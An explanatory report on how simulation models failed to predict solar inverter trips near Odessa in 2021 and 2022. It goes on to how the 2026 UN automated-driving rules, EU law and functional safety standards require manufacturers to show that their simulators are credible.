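Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, while the grid carries alternating current, at 60 cycles a second in North America. An inverter converts direct current to alternating current by switching it electronically at high speed. Its software times the switching with a phase-locked loop, a routine that tracks the grid's voltage cycle. Other routines shut the inverter down if the voltage or frequency passes a limit. An inverter's response to a fault depends mostly on software and settings, while a conventional generator's depends heavily on the physics of a large spinning mass.

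When a failed component causes a short circuit, the voltage drops over a wide area until circuit breakers isolate the fault, usually within a fraction of a second. A plant "rides through" the fault if it stays connected and quickly returns to its earlier output. If many plants drop out together, the grid's frequency falls, and a large enough fall can force operators to cut off customers.

Before a plant connects, its owner gives the grid planner a model of it. The planner adds the model to a simulated grid, applies faults and checks that the plant rides through them. The usual kind, a positive-sequence model, combines the grid's three phases into one quantity and updates it every quarter of a cycle, or about 4 milliseconds. Suppose a fault cuts the voltage on one phase to 40% of normal and leaves the other two unchanged. The model then works with

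(0.4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.8,

or 80% of normal, although an inverter that reacts to the worst phase would react to 40%. A spike that lasts one millisecond can also fall between two steps of the simulation. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model calculates the waveform on every phase in much finer steps, but takes far more work to build and run.

### The faults near Odessa

The May 2021 event began when a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power plant near Odessa while a turbine was starting up for a test. The failure caused a short circuit on one phase, which breakers cleared in three cycles, a twentieth of a second. The gas plant lost 192 megawatts (MW). Solar plants up to 200 miles away lost another 1,112 MW and wind farms 36 MW, according to NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021). NERC writes and enforces reliability rules for the North American grid, and Texas RE is its regional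 partner in Texas.

The solar plants' own controls and protection reduced their output. The breakers that isolated the fault did not disconnect any of them. The last two columns of the table give NERC's view of whether each kind of model can represent the cause accurately.

| Plants | Solar output lost | Cause | Positive-sequence model | EMT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, G, H | 389 MW | Inverters lost track of the grid's rhythm | No | Yes |
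| C, D, I, J | 269 MW | Inverters detected a brief overvoltage | No | Yes |
| K, L | 153 MW | Inverters paused, then recovered too slowly | Not classified | Not classified |
| M | 147 MW | Relays on the plant's internal cables detected an overvoltage | No | Yes |
| A, N | 51 MW | Unknown | – | – |
| F | 48 MW | Inverters misread the frequency | No | Yes |
| E | 21 MW | A relay on an internal cable misread the frequency | No | No |
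| Smaller losses | 34 MW | Not analysed | – | – |

At plants B, G and H, inverters from the same manufacturer shut down when the timing of the grid's voltage jumped, for example by 10 degrees of a 360-degree cycle, which is less than half a millisecond. The inverters stayed off for five minutes before restarting.

At plants I and J, the inverters injected current that pushed an already high voltage above their own limit of 130% of normal. This helped cause the condition that shut them down, and only a closed-loop simulation that includes this response could reproduce it. The older inverters at plants K and L stop briefly when the voltage falls below 90% of normal. They should have recovered quickly, but a separate plant controller held them to a slow rate of increase meant for ordinary operation.

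The relay at plant E calculated a frequency of 56.9 Hz from a distorted waveform and disconnected 25 inverters, although the grid's frequency never fell below about 59.8 Hz. The relay's maker recommends waiting at least five cycles before acting on such a reading, but someone had set the delay to zero.

A second fault near Odessa, on 4 June 2022, had a larger effect. NERC's report put the total loss at 2,555 MW, including 1,711 MW of solar power.

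### Why the models missed the failures

ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, had already simulated single-phase faults like the one in May 2021. Its studies had not predicted the loss of solar output, so the plants had passed when they should have failed.

The choice of model explains part of this. Of the 18 affected solar plants whose models ERCOT reviewed, 16 had positive-sequence models from a standard library, which have adjustable settings but a generic structure. Only two had more detailed models written for the equipment. According to NERC's classification, positive-sequence models cannot accurately represent the causes of at least 874 MW (79%) of the solar loss.

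That share may be too high. NERC puts plants B, G and H in this group, but it describes their shutdowns as a response to a jump in timing, and elsewhere it says positive-sequence models can represent such jumps. If so, the simple models could have included the shutdowns at these three plants, and the share they could not have included falls to 44%.

More detailed models alone would not have been enough, because an EMT model can reproduce a shutdown only if it includes the rule that triggers it. ERCOT had EMT models for 15 of the 18 solar plants, but had received most of them before it introduced detailed quality rules. It generally used them only for special studies, and nobody had checked them thoroughly against the installed equipment. The protection functions that acted in May, with their thresholds and time limits, appeared to be missing from the owners' models. When ERCOT tested models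 with simulated overvoltages and jumps in timing, those for several of the plants did not reproduce the shutdowns.

The grid rules also encouraged owners to treat a minimum requirement as a design target. A NERC standard defined a range of voltages and frequencies within which a plant's protection must not disconnect it. Outside that range, a plant could disconnect but did not have to. Several owners set their protection exactly at the edge of the range, and some could not say what equipment those settings protected. Auditors checked the documents describing the settings but did not check how the plants behaved during faults.

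Once a plant was running, nobody had to compare its behaviour with its model. Most owners did not know that their inverters had responded abnormally until ERCOT asked, and several replied that their plants had "operated as designed". Only one plant could supply high-speed recordings from individual inverters that had shut down, so several of the causes were hard to establish.

Some of the faults were easy to fix. The maker of the inverters at plants G and H had earlier told NERC that the shutdown on loss of synchronism could not be corrected at existing plants. But in June 2021 the operator and the maker disabled it on all 83 inverters and kept other protection in place. The plants then behaved more like their models, which had never included the shutdown.

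The NERC and Texas RE report establishes that the approval process missed a large group of failures. It does not show what share of approved solar models were wrong, because NERC and Texas RE examined only plants that lost more than 10 MW, and ERCOT had no time before publication to check each affected plant's model against what the plant did.

### How often the model matched the plant

In June 2024, NERC asked plant owners across North America for their settings. Henry and Penney (2025) report in *NERC Update to IBRWG* that the responses covered 1,601 plants with more than 185,000 MW of capacity and equipment from 17 makers. NERC (2025) then compared four versions of the same settings for 150 plants: those installed on site, those the owner listed for the model, those in the owner's model file, and those in the shared model of the whole regional grid.

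| Setting | Site matched owner's model file | Site matched grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency changes | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of response when frequency is high | 40% | 30% |
| Strength of response when frequency is low | 41% | 46% |
| Frequency below which it responds | 42% | 35% |
| Frequency above which it responds | 40% | 33% |
| Low voltage at which ride-through mode begins | 38% | 27% |
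| High voltage at which ride-through mode begins | 52% | 37% |

The models were much closer to one another than to the plants. For the low-voltage setting, the owner's list of model settings matched the model file in 93% of cases, while the setting at the site matched the file in only 38%. A planner who compared the list with the file would have found good agreement but learned little about the equipment. Two driving simulators can similarly agree because they share an error.

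These percentages do not show how large the mismatches were or how many would have turned a pass into a fail. Some of the errors may also be in the reported site settings, since many owners did not have the information on hand and relied on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form. But an owner who does not know a plant's settings cannot confirm that its model is right.

NERC also found that about two-thirds of protection settings did not use the inverters' full capability. Many plants could therefore stay connected through worse faults without new equipment. Only 7% of owners submitted both a standard model and a manufacturer-specific one, as federal guidance recommends, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date*.

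### The 2025 alert and the new standards

By 2025 NERC had analysed ten large events since 2016, with unexpected losses totalling about 15,000 MW. Planning studies had not predicted these events, and NERC could not reproduce them afterwards in its own studies. The failure to reproduce them is stronger evidence against the models, because the engineers already knew what had happened.

In *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), an alert issued on 20 May, NERC called on grid companies to publish exactly how plants must behave in a fault. It called on planners to require reports that compare each model with measurements of the real product, and to review the plants already running. It also called on owners to make sure that what they install matches what the planner studied, and to keep the two matched when either changes.

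In the alert, NERC emphasizes firmware, the software built into the equipment. An update can reset a plant's settings to the factory defaults, so a model that was accurate before the update may be wrong afterward. NERC wants owners to check for these resets and to tell planners about changes. Companies had to respond to the alert, but NERC cannot penalize them for declining to follow it.

Binding rules come from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the American transmission grid. Its *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023), known as Order No. 901, required NERC to submit new standards in stages, with the last due by 4 November 2026. Texas RE's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* describes progress up to early 2026. By July 2025, FERC had approved standards on monitoring, riding through faults and dealing with poor performance. It approved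 those on sharing data and checking models on 19 February 2026. NERC was still drafting the last group, on planning and operating studies, and was revising the ride-through rules to deal with exemptions for some projects.

Two of the changes address the lack of checks after a plant starts operating. Owners will have to identify, analyse and correct unexpected losses of output, according to *Risk 5 Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling* from MRO, a regional reliability body in the Midwest. Planners will compare real disturbances with simulations of them, and owners must deal with any model errors the planners report, according to NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 901 Directives* (2025).

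The modelling problem also affects data centres. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* describes a later alert that they can cut their demand during a brief voltage dip faster than planning models may capture.

### The industry's side

The owners' claim that their plants had operated as designed has some merit. NERC and Texas RE themselves trace the failures to missing or unclear requirements, which manufacturers cannot easily design for. MRO's *Inverter Based Resource Performance and Modeling* adds that grid companies had assumed certain behaviour from conventional generators without specifying it, and are only now writing it down for inverters.

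Detailed studies also take time and money, and they delay plants that are waiting to connect. NERC and Texas RE acknowledge that an EMT simulation of the whole Texas grid would be a major undertaking that might need better tools and more staff. They also write that in many cases it isn't realistic to expect both fast approval and thorough study.

Manufacturers often supply detailed models as compiled files that others can run but not read. This is a reasonable way to protect their designs, but it prevents planners from checking whether a shutdown rule is missing. Testing the models against recordings of the real equipment is a good substitute because the manufacturer does not have to reveal any code. Such tests are harder to obtain for old equipment. For example, the maker of the inverters behind 9% of the solar loss in May 2021 had already left the market for large plants.

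Performance in Texas seems to have improved. ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that every ride-through failure in 2025 was below 500 MW, even though in 2021 developers had already signed agreements to connect about 25,000 MW more solar capacity by 2023. Milder faults may explain some of the difference. Owners can also reduce losses by correcting a plant's settings without changing its model, so the improvement is not direct evidence of better models. Some old problems remain, including bad frequency measurements during faults.

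ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026) describes a report on four events in the western grid in 2024. The report again traced the losses to settings, including settings reset by firmware, rather than to fundamental limits of the equipment.

### Lessons for learned controllers

A mismatch between simulated and installed settings should be easier to avoid for a neural network. A developer can run the same file in the simulator and on the machine, and compare checksums to confirm that the two copies are identical. But sensor calibration, time delays, action limits and the thresholds of the protection equipment can still differ from site to site, and each needs to be checked against the simulator.

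Engineers can also list every rule that makes an inverter shut down and check whether the model includes each one. A neural network has no such list, but running the real network in the simulator at least leaves out none of its behaviour.

Checking simulations against real events also works well for learned controllers, provided that the controller stays the same for long enough. An inverter's settings may not change for years, so engineers can still use a fault from 2021 to test its model in 2023. Retraining a neural network, by contrast, is like a firmware update that might change every setting at once. Suppose a group of plants has ten informative faults a year and the developer retrains their shared controller every month. If the faults arrive at random, 43% of the versions will be replaced before any such fault occurs.

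Recorded events are still useful after a controller is retrained. Engineers can reconstruct an event in simulation, check that the old controller behaves there as it did in reality, and then test the new one, as with Waymo's school-bus fix. This works best when the new controller behaves much like the old one. If it injects twice as much current, it will push the simulated grid into conditions that the recording never covered, and the old controller's match with reality will no longer support the result.

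Odessa also shows that testing one plant at a time can miss the main danger. Three manufacturers made all the equipment behind the solar losses that NERC and Texas RE could trace to a maker, and one of them accounted for 63% of those losses. Disconnecting may protect a single plant, as protection layers do in industrial plants, but it endangers the grid when many plants disconnect in the same second. A developer that installs one neural network at a hundred sites creates the same risk, because a disturbance that reaches every site can trigger the same mistake at all of them. The simulation therefore has to include many copies of the controller responding to one event, and the effect of their combined response on the grid.

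## What regulators require before accepting simulated evidence

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted two texts with the same technical requirements for automated cars, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Under both, a manufacturer can use simulated tests to argue that a car is safe, provided it shows that its simulation toolchain is credible. The manufacturer must compare the simulator with the real equipment before relying on it. American grid planners, by contrast, approved solar plants using models that nobody had to compare with the installed equipment.

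### The two UN texts

The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and that they recognize one another's approvals. In this group, which includes the EU, Japan and South Korea, an authority must approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale. A global technical regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to write it into law.

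The global text took effect as a template on the day of the vote, in which Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to *ADS* (2026), a record from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The binding regulation is not yet in force. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the UN's treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

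Both texts require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer needs a safety case and a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Simulation can cover thousands of variations of a hazard, track tests expose the real car to a staged hazard, and road driving can reveal hazards nobody thought to stage.

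Regulators also audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. This partly answers Sifakis's complaint that the industry has no coverage criteria. People still have to judge what is foreseeable, though, and Cruise's staff had considered a pedestrian trapped under a car too far-fetched.

Manufacturers also have some discretion in how they make the comparison with a human driver. Draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers have to explain how they apply it, but the guidance does not recommend any one method. A company could therefore use a model such as Waymo's Reference Driver, whose skill depends on its settings.

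### What a manufacturer has to document about its simulator

*Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by simulation engineer London, explains that the January draft requires manufacturers to describe each virtual toolchain's scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They also have to estimate its numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. London's employer, rFpro, sells driving simulators and so benefits if customers think they need better ones.

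Two weeks before the vote, a proposal recorded in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) made part of this more explicit by adding paragraph 5.2.1.8.1 to the global text. The paragraph requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. Covering each toolchain matters because a developer may use a detailed simulator to test perception and a faster one to test planning. If the faster one supplies the exact position of every pedestrian, its results don't show whether the system can detect them, however good the detailed one is.

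The texts set no numerical threshold for a simulator's accuracy. London writes that the simulator's quality must be proportionate to the risk, and suggests that regulators avoided a fixed figure because accuracy depends heavily on how the simulator is configured. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass or fail criteria.

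A single threshold for simulator error would work badly, because a stopping error of one metre is harmless on an empty road but could kill a pedestrian in a tight space. Without one, however, two authorities could reach different decisions about the same simulator. Since countries recognize one another's approvals, a manufacturer could apply to the more lenient authority.

### A credibility assessment for braking in rain

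Suppose a manufacturer wants to use simulation to support a claim about emergency braking in rain. The figures in this example are invented, but the steps follow a typical credibility assessment.

The manufacturer first states exactly what the toolchain is for. In this case, the claim is that a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) on city asphalt, in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, stops before it reaches a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead. A simulated pass in snow or at motorway speed would fall outside this scope, so it could not support the claim.

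The next step is to work out how accurate the simulator has to be. In the simulation, the car takes 0.3 seconds to start braking and then slows at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

13.4 × 0.3 + 13.4² / (2 × 5) = 22 metres,

which leaves a margin of 3 metres. If the real car would stop more than 3 metres later than the simulated one, the result is a false pass. The required accuracy therefore depends on the margin in the particular claim.

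The manufacturer then checks the input data. The braking rate of 5 m/s² has to come from measurements, and the assessor needs to know which tyres and road surfaces were used in them. If the engineers measured the rate with new tyres and the car reaches only 4.5 m/s² with worn ones, it needs another 2 metres to stop.

The simulated sensors need evidence too, because rain can delay detection, and every tenth of a second of delay adds 1.3 metres to the stopping distance. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) proposes a separate handbook for each sensor model, to show that the model is credible within the simulator that uses it. By contrast, Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has a protocol for virtual crash-avoidance tests that allows simulations to assume perfect perception. That assumption is reasonable for checking how a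 car brakes once it has detected a hazard, but a simulator that relies on it could not support the claim about rain.

Code checks establish whether the simulator solves its own equations correctly. Suppose it updates the car's position 20 times a second, using the speed at the end of each step to calculate the distance travelled. Because the car is slowing down, the simulated braking distance is about a third of a metre too short. Engineers can detect the error by comparing the result with a hand calculation, or by halving the time step, which should halve the error.

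The manufacturer then compares the simulator with physical tests. Say the engineers stage 20 emergency stops on a wet track and simulate each one. The real car travels 0.8 metres farther on average before stopping, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. The engineers have to explain the average difference, which may come partly from the time-step error and partly from brake pressure that builds more slowly in the real car than in the model. If they adjust the simulator to remove the difference, they need new track runs to check the adjusted version. They also need recordings of natural rain, since drops from track sprinklers can differ in size from raindrops and affect the lidar differently.

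In *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues used the results of track tests at a Canadian government test centre to develop a procedure for deciding whether a virtual test platform is good enough.

The engineers can now add up the uncertainties. With only 20 runs, they need an allowance of 2.4 standard deviations, or 1.4 metres, to cover 95% of stops with 95% confidence.

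| Source of error | Extra stopping distance |
|---|---|
| Average difference between track and simulator | 0.8 m |
| Variation between runs | 1.4 m |
| Worn tyres, which the track tests did not include | 2.0 m |
| Total | 4.2 m |

The total is larger than the 3-metre margin, so the simulator does not support the claim, even if the car passed every simulated run. Adding the errors together is cautious, because they will rarely all be large at once. The manufacturer could test worn tyres on the track, or limit the car to 28 mph in rain. At that speed the simulated stopping distance is 19.4 metres and the margin is 5.6 metres, while the errors add up to about 3.9 metres.

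Finally, the assessment covers the people who build and use the toolchain. An engineer who does not know that the rain data end at 10 millimetres an hour might use the simulator to approve driving in much heavier rain, and nothing in the output would look wrong.

### What the assessor can retest

According to the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal for the official guidance, assessors can not only read the documents but also choose scenarios for confirmatory tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operating domain. In the rain example, an assessor might raise the rainfall to 12 millimetres an hour to check whether the car slows down or stops somewhere safe.

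The engineering body SAE proposed that assessors also be able to ask the manufacturer for more scenarios and test evidence, under agreed protocols. In SAE's *ADS* (2026), confirmatory testing is meant to verify that the manufacturer's own testing was accurate, except for road tests that nobody can repeat exactly. The guidance is still a draft, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption.

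Under the Commission's proposal, confirmatory tests can be virtual if they fall within the toolchain's scope. An assessor who reruns a scenario in the manufacturer's simulator can check that the reported result was genuine and try variations the manufacturer left out. But the rerun will repeat any error in how the simulator models rain, so only a physical test can show whether the simulator is right.

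The number of physical tests and how they are chosen affect what they can reveal. Suppose the simulator gives the wrong verdict in 5% of rain scenarios. Ten track tests chosen at random from those rain scenarios would have a 40% chance of including at least one that the simulator got wrong, and the assessor would need 59 tests to raise the chance to 95%. If the manufacturer chooses the ten from the conditions in which it tuned the simulator, the chance could be close to zero.

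### The EU rule and its extension

The method is older than the 2026 texts. A UN group had a draft on assessing the credibility of virtual tests by October 2021 (UNECE, *VMAD Master Document*, 2021). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) then put such a method into binding EU law. The principles in Part 4 of its Annex III for assessing a virtual toolchain cover what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need and whether it suits the intended use. In July 2024, a proposal recorded by UNECE (2024) turned the UN's safety guidelines into draft credibility provisions for the new regulations.

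The EU rule covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a set area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. Manufacturers could initially register only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. A March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, prepares the way for unlimited numbers of self-parking cars but leaves the credibility principles unchanged.

Self-parking cars now have much more specific tests. The cars have a top speed of 30 km/h (about 19 mph) and must avoid hitting anyone who crosses their path. Testers place a small object in up to eight positions, such as on a ramp behind a curve, and the approval authority sets the criteria for passing. Regulators can be this specific because a car park is a small operating domain and the cars are slow. From 30 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 5 metres, so testers can stage many dangerous cases safely and depend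 less on a simulator.

Governments are also discussing whether to allow virtual tests under other vehicle rules. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) describes a workshop that France held in May 2026 with up to 55 participants. Most participants wanted to base the proposal on the new text for automated driving instead of an older regulation on emergency braking, and the group agreed that virtual tests should remain an alternative to physical ones. They had not settled how to treat uncertainty and safety margins, how many levels of credibility to define, or what skills auditors need. France planned another workshop for September.

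A UN regulation on driver assistance systems that help steer and control speed already includes a version of the method, in an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

### China and the United States

China published a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. In January, China's representative had told a UN session that the corresponding national regulation was based on the draft global text, with additional and more detailed provisions. Manufacturers will therefore probably have to produce much the same kind of safety case in China and meet some more specific requirements.

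Sifakis told 肖 that China's approach of writing rules and testing compliance may slow the technology down but will be an advantage in the long run. He contrasted it with the American practice of letting manufacturers publish their own statistics. China is also considering a change to its traffic law that would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for any traffic violation that occurs while the automated system is on. This would give companies a financial reason to look for false passes, regardless of what the standard requires them to document.

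The United States has no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the general safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects once the vehicles are on the road, as in its query about Waymo's cars around school buses. No federal official has to evaluate a company's simulator before its robotaxis carry passengers.

The US government voted for the global text in June. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is then expected to start adding some or all of such a text to its national rules, or to give written reasons if it decides it cannot. NHTSA has also started work on performance requirements for automated driving (*AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, 2026). It is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance,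 which may include chapters on safety cases and testing methods (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

NHTSA has more control over vehicles that need an exemption from existing standards, such as some without a steering wheel. It can allow a small, slow service first and relax the conditions as the system develops. The agency can then base its decisions on how the vehicles have actually performed and rely less on a simulator. However, a company whose cars meet the existing standards can avoid these conditions because it does not need an exemption.

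Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization, welcomed the safety case but warned that without independent evaluation it could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It asked NHTSA to evaluate safety cases itself or require independent experts to do so. One advantage of the American system is that outsiders can check Waymo's crash rates against the company's reports to NHTSA, which would not be possible with a safety case that only the regulator reads.

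### Functional safety standards in industry

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, covers the electronic equipment that keeps a machine safe. In the reactor, that would be the second thermometer and the emergency coolant valve. The standard grades such equipment by safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. At SIL 2, protection that acts only occasionally must fail fewer than one in 100 times it is needed, and at SIL 3, fewer than one in 1,000. Engineers can calculate this rate for random hardware faults. Software does not wear out, so the standard instead recommends techniques for developing and testing it, with stronger recommendations at higher levels.

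One of these techniques is process simulation, in which the real software runs against a simulated plant. The 2010 edition recommends it at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4. The simulated plant has to respond to the software as the real one would, but the 2010 edition, like the UN texts, sets no numerical limit on the simulation's error. It also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

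A learned controller usually sits outside the safety equipment, as part of the plant's ordinary control system. Unless the owner develops that system to the standard, they cannot claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours (about 11 years), which is close to the once in ten years of the earlier reactor example. A billion simulated hours without a failure would not change this limit, so the owner could not use them to justify weaker protection, which limits the damage if a controller wrongly passes in simulation.

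IEC 61508 also classifies software tools by the effect of their errors. An error in a testing tool can hide a fault, while an error in a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, can create one. A simulator used only for testing belongs with the testing tools. But if engineers also train the controller in it, the simulator's errors can become part of the controller's behaviour, so there is a good argument for treating it as strictly as a compiler.

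International work on AI in this field is less settled. *Functional safety and AI systems*, published in 2024 as ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function, and AI technologies by how far existing standards can apply to them. It discusses virtual testing, physical testing and monitoring after release. As a technical report, it contains only guidance. A follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. The University of York has published a general method for building safety cases for autonomous systems, which industrial developers could adapt.

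### Complete documents and a wrong simulator

A manufacturer can complete every part of a credibility assessment and still have a simulator that gives false passes. The model car's simulated depth sensor had the same resolution as the real one, which would have counted in its favour in an assessment, but the simulation still did not show the car's late detection of obstacles. A list of limitations can also only include what someone has noticed, so the rain assessment will omit spray from passing lorries if nobody has thought of it.

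The required comparison with physical tests should expose some of these errors. But the manufacturer normally designs that comparison, and it can choose easy conditions without meaning to deceive, because its engineers understand them best. An authority could reduce this problem by choosing some of the track tests at random after the manufacturer has frozen its simulator and submitted its predictions.

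Assessors also need the skill and information to find mistakes. Participants in the French workshop still listed audit skills among their open questions. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment instructions, while some assessment instructions have no matching requirement. It asked whether the assessment section should be aligned with the requirements, simplified or removed.

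Access becomes harder when one company develops the driving system and another builds the car. Another British paper, on approving driving systems separately from vehicles, lists withheld information as a possible problem. Japan has raised a related concern about end-to-end systems, whose failures can be difficult to reproduce and explain. This makes it harder for an assessor to tell whether the simulator or the controller caused a mismatch. Japan proposed working out the issues before considering changes to the rules.

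The documents are still useful. If a manufacturer states in them that its simulator is valid in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, an assessor can test that claim. A company that has published only a number of simulated miles is much harder to check. London also points out that after an accident, authorities could use the documents to trace where an error occurred.

### The duty to monitor cars in service

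The UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor their cars on the road and report on their safety, so they do not rely entirely on the assessment made before a car goes on sale. Consumer Reports describes three kinds of report in the draft global text: prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. Cars must also carry a system that records safety-related data. The EU's 2022 rule has its own section on in-service reporting. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organizations, argued in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the true test of these systems "will come from operational experience".

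Monitoring can reveal common problems quickly. The EU's original limit allowed a manufacturer to register 1,500 automated cars of one type in a year. If each drove about 650 miles a week, as Waymo's cars did in late 2025, together they would cover about 51 million miles a year. Human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes over that distance, by the benchmark Waymo uses. If the automated cars had injury crashes at twice that rate, the difference would be clear within a month or two.

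Deaths are too rare for this, since the same fleet would need more than five years to drive the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. A fault that appears only in particular conditions can also take a long time to find. If 5% of the miles are in rain, the fleet covers only about 2.5 million wet miles a year, and a pedestrian steps out just ahead of the car on very few of them.

Near misses are more common than crashes and can give an earlier warning. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, tested near-miss indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best indicator, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). That is too imprecise for judging individual events, because normal driving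 is so much more common than crashes, but a rise in the indicator across a whole fleet could still reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

Consumer Reports wants American reports to include the miles driven and to state whether the car was outside its operating domain and whether a remote assistant was involved. Without the mileage, a regulator cannot tell whether a fleet has many reports because it is dangerous or because it is large. The remote assistant's role matters because assistants can make mistakes, as one did about a school bus in Austin. The United Kingdom has suggested that the UN consider new requirements for how cars should behave when expected remote support does not arrive.

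Software updates make both approval and monitoring harder. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through a company's procedures for data, testing and change control, instead of requiring a new approval for every model update. Manufacturers could then fix dangerous faults faster. But an update like Waymo's in August 2025, which introduced the school-bus fault, could also reach the road without any outside check, and regulators would again have to rely on reports of incidents on public roads to discover the fault.
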